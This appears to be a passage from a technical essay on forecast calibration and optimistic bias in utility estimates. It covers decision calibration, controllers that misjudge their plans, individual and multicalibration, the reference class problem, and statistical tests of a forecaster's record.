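An empty interval contributes 0, so $\mathrm{UC}^{+}$ is never negative, and equals 0 exactly when no level of forecast is too high on average. For the hundred projects it is 5, which comes from the interval around 60. If the forecasts of 60 had been right and only those of 40 too low, UC would still be 5 but $\mathrm{UC}^{+}$ would be 0. Bounded inductive rationality, a theory of agents with limited computing power, also has a criterion that rules out only overestimation.

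Even the signed version can be positive because of overestimates for options that nobody would choose. If projects with a forecast of 40 were worth 30, and those with a forecast of 60 were worth 60, $\mathrm{UC}^{+}$ would be 5, but the ministry would not be disappointed. Computing $\mathrm{UC}^{+}$ over only the funded projects gives 0, which is the relevant value for the ministry.

### From forecasts of outcomes to forecasts of utility

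Many systems forecast outcomes, such as rain or illness, and leave the utilities to whoever uses the forecasts. Höltgen gives an example in which carrying an umbrella has utility 0 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home has utility −3 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Someone who trusts the forecast should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%.

Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 10% on fifty days and 50% on another fifty, and it rains on 15 days in each group. The forecasts add up to 30 rainy days, which matches the actual number. A person who follows them takes the umbrella on the 50% days, expecting a total utility of −25, and leaves it at home on the others, expecting −15. The actual totals are −35 and −45, a loss of 80 instead of the expected 40. Carrying the umbrella every day would have given a total utility of −70.

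To predict their utility, this person needs the forecast number of rainy days to be right separately for the days they take the umbrella and the days they don't. Other people have different thresholds for taking one. Calibration at each level of the rain forecast is enough for all of them, provided their utilities are the same every day.

When there are many possible outcomes, calibration for every forecast is much harder to achieve. A forecast is then a whole list of probabilities, and the amount of data needed to check every possible list can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a weaker requirement, decision calibration. A decision maker has $K$ actions, a loss function $\ell$ and a rule $\delta$ that turns the forecast $\hat p(X)$ into an action. Decision calibration requires

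$$E\big[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big]=E\big[\ell(Y,\delta(\hat p(X)))\big],$$

where $\hat Y$ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast probabilities and $Y$ is the real one. The left side is the loss the decision maker expects, and the right side is the true average loss. The equation has to hold for every loss function with $K$ actions, and for every rule that would be optimal for some such loss function if the forecasts were right. Since a loss function can be zero for all actions but one, it also has to hold separately over the cases that lead to each action.

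*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses "no surprises" to mean that expected and true average loss agree. Decision calibration guarantees this for every decision maker with at most $K$ actions, even if the forecaster knows nothing about their losses. It also guarantees that they cannot lower their average loss by following a rule suited to some other $K$-action loss function.

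The guarantee applies only to decision rules that use the forecast alone, so it does not cover a doctor who also considers the patient's age. It also requires the loss to depend only on the outcome and the action, so it does not cover someone for whom an umbrella is less useful on windy days. Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantee concerns averages over a population, and that a hospital cannot promise any single patient a low expected loss.

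To achieve decision calibration, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm searches for the division of the forecasts into $K$ regions, with straight boundaries, that reveals the largest average errors. It then shifts the forecasts in each region by the average error there, and repeats. For a tolerance of $\epsilon$, it needs on the order of $K/\epsilon^2$ rounds, and the data it needs grows only polynomially with $K$, $1/\epsilon$ and the number of outcomes. Finding the worst division takes the most computation. According to Hegazy and colleagues, measuring decision calibration takes time exponential in the number of outcomes even with two actions, so Zhao and colleagues use an approximate search.

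They tested the correction on images of skin lesions from seven categories, where a hospital must decide whether to treat. Before the correction, the true loss was generally much greater than the loss implied by the classifier's probabilities, which is optimism in the sense used here. Afterwards the two almost matched. On everyday images from 1,000 categories, the correction still helped, but less, and it was more prone to overfitting.

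### A controller that misjudges its own plans

Engineering systems often have costs that depend on the situation, which puts them outside the scope of decision calibration as Zhao and colleagues define it. Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, studies controllers that forecast a disturbance, compare possible plans and choose the best. In the simplest case, the forecast is the probability $p$ of an event, and plan $a$ in situation $h$ has the forecast utility

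$$U_h(a,p)=c_h(a)+r_h(a)\,p.$$

The plan's sensitivity, $r_h(a)$, is the amount its utility changes if the event happens. With $y=1$ if the event happens and $y=0$ otherwise, the mean error in valuing the chosen plan is $E[r_h(a)(p-y)]$. This mean can be far from zero even when errors in the probabilities cancel at a given forecast level, because the sensitivity varies from one situation to another.

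A version of Preciado's two-situation example shows how a calibrated forecast can still lead to overestimated utility. The two situations are equally common, and an event is forecast with 50% probability in both. Its real probability is 40% in one and 60% in the other, which averages to 50%, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The chosen plan gains 1 if the event happens in the 40% situation and loses 1 if it happens in the 60% situation. The controller's predicted utility therefore averages 0, but the actual average is $(0.4-0.6)/2=-0.1$. Checking each situation separately would reveal the error, but sorting by forecast probability would not, because that probability is the same in both situations.

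Preciado tested whether a learned forecaster has this problem without anyone building it in, using a simulated object that one of two winds pushes for six steps. The controller plans all six steps in advance, with penalties for missing a target position, for speed and for effort. The 240 starting contexts combine eight positions, six velocities and five levels of a signal. The real chance of the stronger wind depends on all three, but the forecaster learned from 20,000 episodes using only the signal.

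The controller underestimates the cost of its chosen plans by 0.123 on average, about 4% of their cost, so it overestimates their utility by the same amount. This happens even though the forecaster scores very well by the usual measure, with a calibration error of 0.005 over ten bins, or about half a percentage point.

Preciado then compared two corrections that used the same 10,000 further episodes and had the same number of adjustable terms. The tailored correction used the sensitivities of the controller's plans. The generic correction ignored the controller and used simple combinations of position, velocity and signal.

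| Forecaster | Mean cost of chosen plans | Cost above what the controller expected | Ten-bin calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.020 | 0.123 | 0.005 |
| Tailored correction | 2.942 | −0.009 | 0.014 |
| Generic correction | 2.922 | −0.010 | 0.020 |
| Real probabilities | 2.919 | 0 | 0 |

The tailored correction reduced costs by 2.6% and the generic one by 3.2%, and the generic one did better in all 200 repetitions with new correction data. The generic correction had an advantage because its terms were the ones Preciado used to define the real probabilities. Still, the result gives no reason to prefer a correction built around the controller. Measuring the error in the chosen plans' utility helps find the problem, even if improving the forecasts in general is the better way to fix it.

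The ten-bin error ranks the three learned forecasters in exactly the wrong order. An auditor who relied on it would have kept the forecaster with the most expensive plans and the most optimistic forecasts for them.

### When the mix of situations changes

An unchanged forecaster may pass an audit this year and fail next year if the mix of contexts changes. Preciado kept the uncorrected forecaster, the controller and the probability of each wind in each context fixed, and varied only how often the object starts fast or slow. The controller's optimism was 0.030 at one extreme, where the slowest starts were nine times as common as the fastest, and 0.216 at the other, where the ratio was reversed.

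The reason is simple to write down. Let $t$ measure the shift towards fast starts, from −0.8 to 0.8, with 0 for the original mix. The optimism is then

$$m_0+t\,m_1,$$

where $m_0$ is the mean error in the original mix and $m_1$ measures how strongly the errors rise with starting velocity. Here $m_0$ is 0.123 and $m_1$ is about 0.116. An ordinary audit estimates only $m_0$. Preciado constructed a case in which $m_0$ is exactly 0 and the forecasts are also calibrated at every level, but the controller is too pessimistic by 0.049 when fast starts dominate and too optimistic by the same amount when slow ones do.

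If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are both zero, the controller's valuations are right on average for every mix in this range. An auditor can check both values from the original data, without waiting for the mix to change, but must decide in advance which features of the mix might change. For simultaneous shifts in position, velocity and signal, Preciado found that three extra checks were necessary. Two well-chosen checks reduced the largest possible error from about 0.185 to 0.035.

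These checks need a lot of data. In a related simulation, 2,000 episodes were too few to distinguish a built-in optimism of 0.028 from zero. Preciado therefore ran a final test with 100,000 new episodes and a tolerance fixed beforehand at 0.04. Both corrected forecasters passed for every mix in the velocity range, and the uncorrected one passed for none. At a tolerance of 0.02, neither corrected forecaster passed for any mix. Preciado knew the simulated probabilities when choosing the tolerance and points out that this made the main result highly predictable.

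The method also assumes that the chance of each wind in a given context stays the same. A real shift may well change these chances too, for example if fast starts become common because the object has moved to a windier place. And the simulated controller carries out its whole plan, whereas most predictive controllers replan after each step.

### Valuing a choice and making the best one

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for making decisions. Gopalan and Hu give the example of one that always predicts the average. In the umbrella example it rains on 30 days in 100, so this forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Its user always carries the umbrella, expects a total utility of −70 and gets −70. Someone who knew each day's weather would get 0. The constant forecaster also passes the test for decision calibration, which is why Zhao and colleagues separately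 require that their correction not increase the forecasts' squared error.

Its user makes no error in valuing the choice but could do much better with other information. Let $a$ be the chosen option, $b$ the best available option and $U$ the true expected utility. The valuation error is $\hat U(a)-U(a)$, and the regret, as before, is $U(b)-U(a)$. Either can be zero while the other is large.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe forecasts of 40% and 60% for events that happen 20% and 80% of the time. A person who gets 1 for guessing the weather correctly and 0 otherwise expects 0.6 per day and receives 0.8. The expected payoff is wrong by 0.2, but the regret is zero because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the real chance. If the forecasts are instead 20% and 80% and the real chances are 40% and 60%, the person is optimistic by 0.2, still without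 regret. With Höltgen's umbrella payoffs, however, a forecast of 20% when the real chance is 40% leads to the wrong choice.

Preciado gives an example of the opposite kind. A plan $a$ between −1 and 1 has utility $ap-a^2/2$, where $p$ also lies between −1 and 1. If the forecast of $p$ is 0, the best plan appears to be $a=0$, which has utility 0 whatever $p$ turns out to be, so the valuation is always right. But if $p$ is really 1, $a=1$ would have given 0.5.

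| Decision | Forecast utility of the choice | True expected utility of the choice | Best available | Valuation error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the weather; forecast 20%, real chance 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Leave the umbrella; forecast 20%, real chance 40% | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plan $a=0$; forecast $p=0$, real $p=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two quantities are connected. The system chose $a$, so $\hat U(a)\ge\hat U(b)$, and it follows that

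$$U(b)-U(a)\;\le\;\big[\hat U(a)-U(a)\big]+\big[U(b)-\hat U(b)\big].$$

Regret is at most the overestimate of the chosen option plus the underestimate of the best one. Removing optimism about chosen options addresses only the first term. In the last row of the table, all the regret comes from the second term, because the forecast utility of $a=1$ was −0.5 but its real utility was 0.5.

Some regret comes from misreading the forecasts and could be avoided by using the same forecasts better. Gopalan and colleagues study how well an auditor can measure this avoidable regret for yes-or-no events. In general, no finite amount of data is enough if the auditor considers every possible remapping of the forecasts. Measurement becomes practical when the auditor considers only remappings that preserve the forecasts' order, and the avoidable loss is then at most twice the worst-interval error of the probabilities.

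Regret at missing a better option is harder to measure, and the difficulty depends on what the decision-maker learns afterwards. Anyone who knows the day's weather can work out the utility of both taking an umbrella and leaving it, so a diary of forecasts and rain is enough to calculate the regret for any umbrella rule. The ministry learns only what its funded projects were worth. It can calculate from its records that its disappointment was 10 each time, but it cannot tell whether the projects it turned down were worth 20 or 80.

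## Calibration of individual predictions

Suppose a system forecasts a value of 50 for every project that reaches the ministry, although half of the projects are worth 70 and the other half 30. The projects are worth 50 on average, and 50 is the only value the system forecasts, so the forecasts are calibrated and the worst-interval error is zero. If each project costs 45, the ministry funds them all and gains an average of 5 per project, as it expected.

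Then the mix changes, as it did for Preciado's controller, and only projects worth 30 arrive, perhaps because developers know what their projects are worth and have started selling the good ones to private buyers. Every forecast is now 20 too high, and the ministry loses 15 per project. Its old records show outcomes of both 70 and 30, but chance could have produced the same spread.

*Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (Gatti, 2026) gives a similar example with three kinds of case, whose true means are 2, 6 and 10. These could be insurance customers with those expected claims, with the last two kinds equally common. An insurer that charges 2 to the first kind and 8 to everyone else breaks even at each price. But customers with expected claims of 6 pay 2 too much, and if they leave, the insurer loses 2 on each remaining customer who pays 8.

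### Mean utility and whole distributions

Let $x$ be the description of a case that the forecaster works from. A forecast of mean utility is individually calibrated if

$$\hat U(x)=E[u\mid X=x]$$

for almost every $x$. Gatti calls this strong calibration.

Some systems forecast a whole probability distribution over outcomes. Let $H_x(y)$ be the forecast probability that a case with description $x$ has an outcome of at most $y$. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, call a forecaster individually calibrated if, for every $x$, $H_x(Y)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, where $Y$ is the actual outcome. This means that for each description, the outcome must fall below the forecast's 10% point 10% of the time, below its median half of the time, and so on.

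If the forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same description, this second definition requires the forecast distribution to equal the true one, so the mean is right too. But a correct mean does not guarantee a correct distribution. For a project that pays 0 or 100 with equal chance, a forecast of "between 40 and 60, on average 50" has the right mean but greatly understates the risk.

A distribution forecast can also pass an average test by giving up on the cases with the widest range of outcomes. Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, describe outcomes spread evenly between 0 and $x$, with $x$ itself spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each $x$, a forecaster must name an upper limit, so that 90% of all outcomes fall below their limits and the limits are as low as possible on average. The best strategy is to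 name $x$, which is always high enough, whenever $x$ is below 0.9, and to name 0 for all larger values of $x$, even though every outcome there will exceed it.

### From single cases to the average

Zhao, Ma and Ermon place two kinds of group calibration between the individual and the average, and each requirement implies the next.

| Requirement | Forecasts must be right on average over | The forecast of 50 for every project | Can data confirm it for fixed forecasts? |
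|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | each description by itself | fails, if descriptions separate the two kinds | no |
| Every large group | any set that holds at least a given share of cases | fails, if the set may hold half of the cases | no |
| Named groups | each set on a list drawn up beforehand | depends on the list | yes, with enough cases in each |
| Average | all cases together | passes | yes |

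For mean utilities, calibration over every large group is nearly as strong as individual calibration. If every group containing at least 5% of cases has a mean error of at most 2 points, then fewer than 5% of cases can have forecasts more than 2 points too high. Otherwise, those cases would form a group with a mean error above 2 points.

Calibration given the forecast is a form of calibration over named groups, in which the forecasts define the groups. It reveals less when the forecasts vary less. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where wet and dry days alternate, and a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts pass both the average test and the test at each forecast level, but fail when odd-numbered days are tested alone. Dawid's strictest criterion therefore lets the tester select days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew at the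 time, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

Real forecasts can be miscalibrated even when they are checked on only a few groups. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) discusses a system in Wisconsin's public schools that forecasts each student's chance of graduating on time. The authorities sort students into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. High-risk students do graduate less often than the others, but the average forecasts within the categories do not match the actual graduation rates.

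### Why no dataset can certify every forecast

A detailed description rarely occurs twice, so a dataset usually contains at most one outcome for each. Zhao, Ma and Ermon consider a deterministic forecaster, which gives a fixed distribution for each description, and any procedure that takes the forecaster and a finite dataset and outputs "calibrated" or "not calibrated". They prove that if no description recurs and the procedure outputs "calibrated" with probability $\kappa$ in some world, then there is another world in which the forecasts are badly wrong for every case and the procedure still outputs "calibrated" with probability at least $\kappa$.

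We build the second world by drawing one outcome for each description from its real chances and fixing it permanently. A project that had an even chance of paying 0 or 100 now either always pays 0 or always pays 100. Because each case turns up only once, anyone who samples cases without knowing which fixed world was drawn sees data with exactly the same statistics as before. The procedure therefore still answers "calibrated" with probability $\kappa$ on average over all the fixed worlds, so in at least one of them the probability is at least $\kappa$.

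In that world the forecasts are miscalibrated, because each case's outcome always falls at the same quantile of its forecast distribution, when every quantile should be equally likely. Zhao, Ma and Ermon measure this miscalibration as the distance from a uniform distribution. The distance can be at most 1/2, and here it is at least 1/4 for every case.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe two worlds that no record of rainfall can distinguish. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God picked half of the days at random before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and certain to stay dry on the rest.

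Therefore, no learning method can guarantee an individually calibrated deterministic forecaster, because the guarantee would itself certify individual calibration. Data can still show that a forecaster is not individually calibrated. Gatti notes that if $\hat U$ is individually calibrated, its errors average to zero when weighted by any function of the description. Gatti uses part of the data to search for a weighting that gives a nonzero average, and the rest to test it. A failed test rules out individual calibration, but a pass means only that the test detected no error with this weighting.

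Liu and colleagues object that the proof measures calibration in a way that makes sense only for continuous outcomes, but then uses a world in which each outcome is fixed. Zhao, Ma and Ermon point out that outcomes spread over a very narrow range would work in the proof as well as fixed ones, so this objection doesn't make certification possible. But Liu and colleagues also assume that similar cases have similar chances, and the proof no longer works under that assumption because it rules such worlds out.

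### Forecasts with a random element

Zhao, Ma and Ermon avoid their impossibility result by randomizing the forecasts. For each case, the forecaster draws a number $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then issues a distribution whose $r$-quantile should match the actual outcome. With $r=0.1$ the forecast should be too high, with 90% of its probability above the outcome, and with $r=0.9$ it should be too low. The outcome's position in the forecast, $H_x(y)$, is then uniformly distributed because $r$ is. One outcome per case is enough to check this, since the tester only has to see whether $H_x(y)$ is close to the drawn $r$.

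Suppose the descriptions of the projects worth 70 or 30 give no clue to which is which. A forecaster could issue a normal distribution for each project, with a standard deviation of 400 and a mean drawn at random from another normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 400. The difference between 70 and 30 is tiny on this scale, so for both kinds of project, the percentile of the true value within its forecast is almost uniformly distributed. The property holds for every project to within 0.02 in cumulative probability, but the forecasts are worthless because a fifth of them have means below −463 or above 563.

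Averaging many draws for the same project does not help, because it gives one fixed distribution for both kinds of project, with mean 50 and a standard deviation of about 566. A project worth 70 then falls at the 51st percentile every time, since all the variation came from the draw and averaging removes it.

Because useless forecasts can have the property, Zhao, Ma and Ermon train their forecaster both to match $H_x(y)$ to $r$ and to concentrate probability near the outcome, which is the usual goal. They say the method works best when the description nearly determines the outcome and most of the uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. In tests on crime rates in American communities, forecasters trained with more weight on matching $H_x(y)$ to $r$ had wider distributions and were better calibrated on the worst group containing a fifth of the test data. Recalibrating a conventional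 forecaster after training improved its average calibration but did little for the worst group.

They also simulated a bank that lends to customers with a credit score above some minimum. The bank loses 3 on each unqualified borrower and approves anyone whose forecast chance of being unqualified is 25% or less, which is the right rule if it earns 1 on each qualified borrower. A fixed forecaster overrates the same customers every time, and those customers learn to apply. When the forecast is random, an overrated customer cannot be sure of approval.

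In the simulation, customers knew their own scores and used the results of earlier applicants to predict whether applying would be worthwhile. The bank did better with the randomised forecaster than with a conventional one. When customers applied at random, the bank did worse with the randomised forecaster, because it accepted the drawbacks of randomising for protection it didn't need. The scores were a classifier's output with a little noise added, so the descriptions almost determined them, a setting that suits the method.

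The argument limits the share of applicants who are both unqualified and approved to 25%. This protection is also narrower than Zhao, Ma and Ermon suggest when they say that at most 25% of approvals can go to unqualified customers, whoever applies. If only unqualified customers apply, every approval is a mistake. The bank also has to keep to one draw per customer, because a customer who could reapply and get a new draw each time would eventually succeed.

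This form of calibration also does not rule out optimistic bias. Suppose a project is worth exactly 50. The forecaster issues normal distributions, half of them centred too high with a standard deviation of 30 and half centred too low with a standard deviation of 10. Each mean's distance from 50 is the absolute value of a standard normal draw times that forecast's standard deviation. The percentile at which 50 falls in the forecast is then uniformly distributed, as calibration requires, but the forecast means average about 58. A check for optimistic bias in predicted utilities therefore has to test the means as well.

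### Many groups at once

Another approach keeps the forecasts fixed and requires less than individual calibration. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which requires a forecaster to be right on average, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, over every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap, and the forecasts may define some of them.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) explains how to achieve it with repeated shifts like those used for decision calibration. Each shift corrects the forecasts for a group on which their average error $b$ is more than $\epsilon$ in either direction. If the group holds a share $\mu$ of all cases, the shift lowers the mean squared error by $\mu b^2$. The mean squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

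Suppose the ministry's projects worth 30 all come from one region and the list of groups includes regions. The forecasts for that region are 20 too high and cover half the projects, so lowering them to 30 reduces the mean squared error from 400 to 200. Raising the other forecasts to 70 reduces it to zero. If the list leaves out regions, every forecast stays at 50.

The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups need roughly twice as much as a thousand. It also grows as the smallest group gets rarer, which prevents the method from covering individual cases. Computation also limits the method. Zhao, Ma and Ermon note that there is probably no efficient algorithm for covering every group that a small circuit could pick out.

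Two multicalibrated forecasters can still disagree about many cases. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein showed how to use such disagreement to improve the forecasts. If two models differ by more than $\epsilon$ on at least a share $\epsilon$ of cases, then one of them is higher by more than $\epsilon$ on at least a share $\epsilon/2$ of all cases. On that set, their average forecasts differ by more than $\epsilon$, so at least one model's average is more than $\epsilon/2$ from the true average. Comparing the forecasts with outcomes identifies which model is off, and shifting its forecasts on that set makes it more accurate. Repeating this produces two models that agree almost everywhere.

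Roth and Tolbert estimate that getting models to agree within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 data points. This assumes that the models' forecasts lie between 0 and 1 and that their mean squared error starts at 0.1 or less. The number of rounds and data points needed does not depend on how detailed the descriptions are.

Roth and colleagues stress that two models can agree and both be wrong. Suppose half of the projects have a true value of 70 and half have a true value of 30, and model A predicts 50 for all of them. If model B correctly predicts which projects are which, the data refute A, and correcting A makes both models right. But if B assigns its 70s and 30s by guesswork, the projects in each of its groups average 50. B is then corrected to 50, and the two models agree on a forecast that is wrong by 20 for every project.

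Some disagreement also remains after two models are reconciled. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom the models still differ and gets little comfort from the models' agreement about everyone else. They answer that such people are rare enough for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt.

### Assuming that similar cases are alike

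Liu and colleagues assume that the chances change gradually with the description. A forecaster can then learn about one case from its neighbours. Their method first fits a model of the mean, and then, for each new case, looks at how far that model missed on nearby cases. If descriptions have $d$ numerical features, the points of the error distribution change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and there are $n$ past cases, the mean squared error of the estimates is of the order of

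$$L^{2d/(d+2)}\,n^{-2/(d+2)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. They also show that no method can improve on this rate in general.

Reducing this error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data with one feature, a million times as much with ten, and $10^{11}$ times as much with twenty. Fitting the mean first helps, because what is left over usually varies less from case to case, which makes $L$ smaller. But Liu and colleagues prove that without any assumption of gradual change, the estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly.

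The assumption is sensible for a physical quantity such as load on a bridge. It is harder to defend for projects or people, where a single contract clause or a single gene may greatly change the value. It also applies only to recorded features. If nothing in the description distinguishes projects worth 70 from those worth 30, the method will give 50, the correct average for projects of that description.

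### Does a single case have a chance of its own?

By the definition above, a forecast of 50 for a project worth 70 is wrong only if $x$ contains something that distinguishes the two kinds of project. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes with different averages, and it is not obvious which average applies to it.

Roth and Tolbert take an example from the philosophical literature, in which 1,000 people attended a rodeo and only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian former Scout there. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Taken together, however, the counts show that Alfred paid, because only one person outside the Scouts paid, so at least one of the two Canadians who paid was a Scout.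 Usually the available information does not settle an individual case in this way.

Medicine has the same problem. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Dawid notes that the figure apparently came from a genetics company's website, which gave "up to 87%" for women with a mutation in either of two genes. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews evidence that valid methods often give the same patient very different risks. It suggests that these differences may be more than statistical noise, because a patient may have no unique risk to estimate.

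People often treat the problem as an objection to one theory, frequentism, which identifies probabilities with frequencies in a class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival theories each have a version of it, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Defenders of single-case chances have replied in several ways:

- *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) holds that a physical theory can determine the correct class, so that there is a fact about the chance. It accepts that the fact may be out of an agent's reach.
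- *The propensity theory* (2007) restates the idea that a set-up has a built-in tendency to produce an outcome, using causal models, and maintains that this solves the problem.
- Höltgen accepts that every probability depends on a method that selects some features of a situation and ignores others. Two doctors who use different categories are using different methods, and the useful question is whether each method predicts the right totals for the sets that matter to the user.

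The first two replies work best where the mechanism has a well-tested theory, as with dice or radioactive atoms. For a railway or a patient, somebody has to choose the causal model. Roth and Tolbert point out that any such model needs checking against data on many cases, which again requires choosing a reference class.

Dawid goes furthest, and says of objective individual risks that "there are no such things". He still considers some forecasts better than others. If two forecasters use the same information, and each stays calibrated on every series of cases that this information can pick out, their forecasts must converge in the long run, and are then correct relative to that information. Someone with more information would have different correct forecasts, which would average 50 over the cases where the first forecaster says 50. On this view, 50 and 70 can both be right for the same project,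 for people who know different things. However, the result does not determine any single forecast, because changing a finite number of forecasts does not affect long-run calibration.

The relative view is more useful for measuring optimism. If the world is deterministic, only a perfect prediction would match a case's own chances in the absolute sense, and every other forecast would fail, even if honest. Under the relative view, an auditor can ask whether the forecast is right given what the forecaster knew or could have looked up.

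### One irreversible choice

A town has one chance to build a tunnel. The tunnel would cost 45, and a forecaster with a good record values it at 50. The record is evidence of how such forecasts turn out on average. Höltgen calculates how often a sample of past cases would fail to reveal a serious error. If probability forecasts are 0.2 too high over a whole population, at most about one in ten samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 0.05, and at most four in a thousand samples of 500 would. A long record with a small average error is therefore good evidence about the next batch of cases from the same source, provided that nothing has skewed the sample.

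To apply the record to this tunnel, the town must also see no reason to treat the tunnel differently from the past cases, so that shuffling them all would not change its expectations. Dawid describes this judgement as exchangeability. The cases can differ, as long as the town cannot tell how. If the town can make this judgement, 50 is a reasonable figure to act on. It cannot do so if the builder knows more than the forecaster and chose which tunnel to offer, or if the town picked this tunnel from many because its forecast was the highest.

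The town may need to know more than the average. If a result below 40 would bankrupt it, forecasts of 50 could be perfectly calibrated whether the chance of ruin is zero or one half. The town should look at the spread of past outcomes among projects with the same forecast. If half of those projects were worth 30, and the tunnel is exchangeable with them, the chance of ruin is one half. The town can still do more research before it builds, which might show which group the tunnel belongs to.

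Narrowing the comparison to tunnels in similar rock makes the record more relevant but leaves fewer cases to check it with. Dawid accepts this trade-off and thinks a forecaster may do well to deliberately use a few simple characteristics, since forecasts based on them are easier to validate. In his example of a prisoner up for parole, he says that a forecaster who has passed many tests deserves "some limited confidence" about that prisoner.

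A national government is in a better position than the town. Höltgen shows that a pool of forecasts from several calibrated methods is also calibrated, and that most large subsets of the pool are nearly calibrated. A government that makes one irreversible choice about a tunnel, another about a vaccine and hundreds more in other fields can therefore expect errors in its probability forecasts to largely cancel, if no single choice has much higher stakes than the rest and the same misfortune does not affect them all. The town has only the tunnel to decide on, but it can commission a second forecast from different data, as in Kasey's case. If the second forecast is 48, building still looks worthwhile. If it is 30, the decision depends on which forecaster is right, and the town has good reason to pay for more investigation before building.

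## Testing a completed record for optimism

Before the town relies on its forecaster's valuation of the tunnel, it can test the forecaster's record if it has a list of finished cases with the forecast and realised utility of each. It can test whether the mean error, forecast minus realised utility, is above zero, and then whether the errors depend on the size of the forecast.

### The mean error and its lower limit

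For $n$ independent cases, the tester subtracts each outcome from its forecast, averages the errors to get $\bar e$, and calculates their standard deviation $s$. The one-sided 95% lower limit for the bias is

$$L=\bar e-1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

If $L$ is above zero, the record is evidence of optimism, because an unbiased forecaster would produce such a record only about 5% of the time. Small samples need a larger multiplier than 1.645, such as 1.83 for ten cases.

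Suppose 400 cases have a mean error of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $L$ is about 0.019, which is evidence of optimism. With the same mean and standard deviation from only 100 cases, $L$ is about −0.022. This does not rule out optimism, since the matching upper limit is 0.142 and the bias could be more than twice the measured 0.06.

The software agents gave 100 proposed fixes a 73% chance of success, but 35% worked, a mean error of 0.38. If the errors had a standard deviation of about 0.5, $L$ is about 0.30, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

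The tester must decide to look for optimism before seeing the errors. Someone who first checks the sign of the mean error and then tests in that direction will raise a false alarm 10% of the time instead of 5%. The 5% rate also assumes a single test at the end, since checking after every new outcome creates many more chances for a false alarm.

### How many cases are enough

A test can easily miss a small bias. Let the true bias be $\delta$ and the standard deviation of the errors be $\sigma$. The test detects optimism when the mean error exceeds $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. For this to happen 80% of the time, $\delta$ must be another $0.842\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ above that threshold, which gives

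$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Yes-or-no outcomes with roughly even chances have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The test then needs about 155 cases to detect a bias of 0.10, about 620 for 0.05 and nearly 3,900 for 0.02. With only 155 cases, an auditor would detect a bias of 0.05 about a third of the time.

These figures assume independent errors. If the cases fall into groups of $m$, and errors in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of cases is

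$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose the 620 cases come from 20 years, with 31 cases a year, and errors from the same year have a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is then 4, so the record is equivalent to 155 independent cases. If all 620 cases come from one year, they are equivalent to about ten, and adding more cases from that year cannot raise the number above ten.

With 20 years of data, the auditor can average the errors within each year and test the 20 averages, using a multiplier of 1.73. The auditor can't tell from a single year of data whether the forecaster is biased or the year was bad.

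### The intercept and the slope

A mean error of zero may hide high forecasts that are too high and low forecasts that are too low. To check for this, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fit a straight line to the outcomes:

$$u=a+b\,\hat U+\text{noise}.$$

If the forecasts are right on average at every level, the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. Otherwise, the line gives a forecast of $v$ an expected error of $(1-b)v-a$. The table shows four possible results for forecasts that average 50.

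| Intercept | Slope | Mean outcome when the forecast is 20 | Mean outcome when the forecast is 80 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 80 | Right at both levels |
| −10 | 1 | 10 | 70 | Every forecast is 10 too high |
| 25 | 0.5 | 35 | 65 | Forecasts are too extreme |
| −25 | 1.5 | 5 | 95 | Forecasts are not extreme enough |

The mean error is zero in every row except the second. But when the slope is 0.5, a system that acts only on forecasts of 80 gets 15 less than forecast each time. Noisy estimates produce this pattern, which leads to the optimizer's curse.

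The intercept is hard to interpret alone because it estimates the average outcome when the forecast is zero, which may be far outside the range of recorded forecasts. In the last row it is negative even though the forecasts are unbiased on average and the highest ones are too low.

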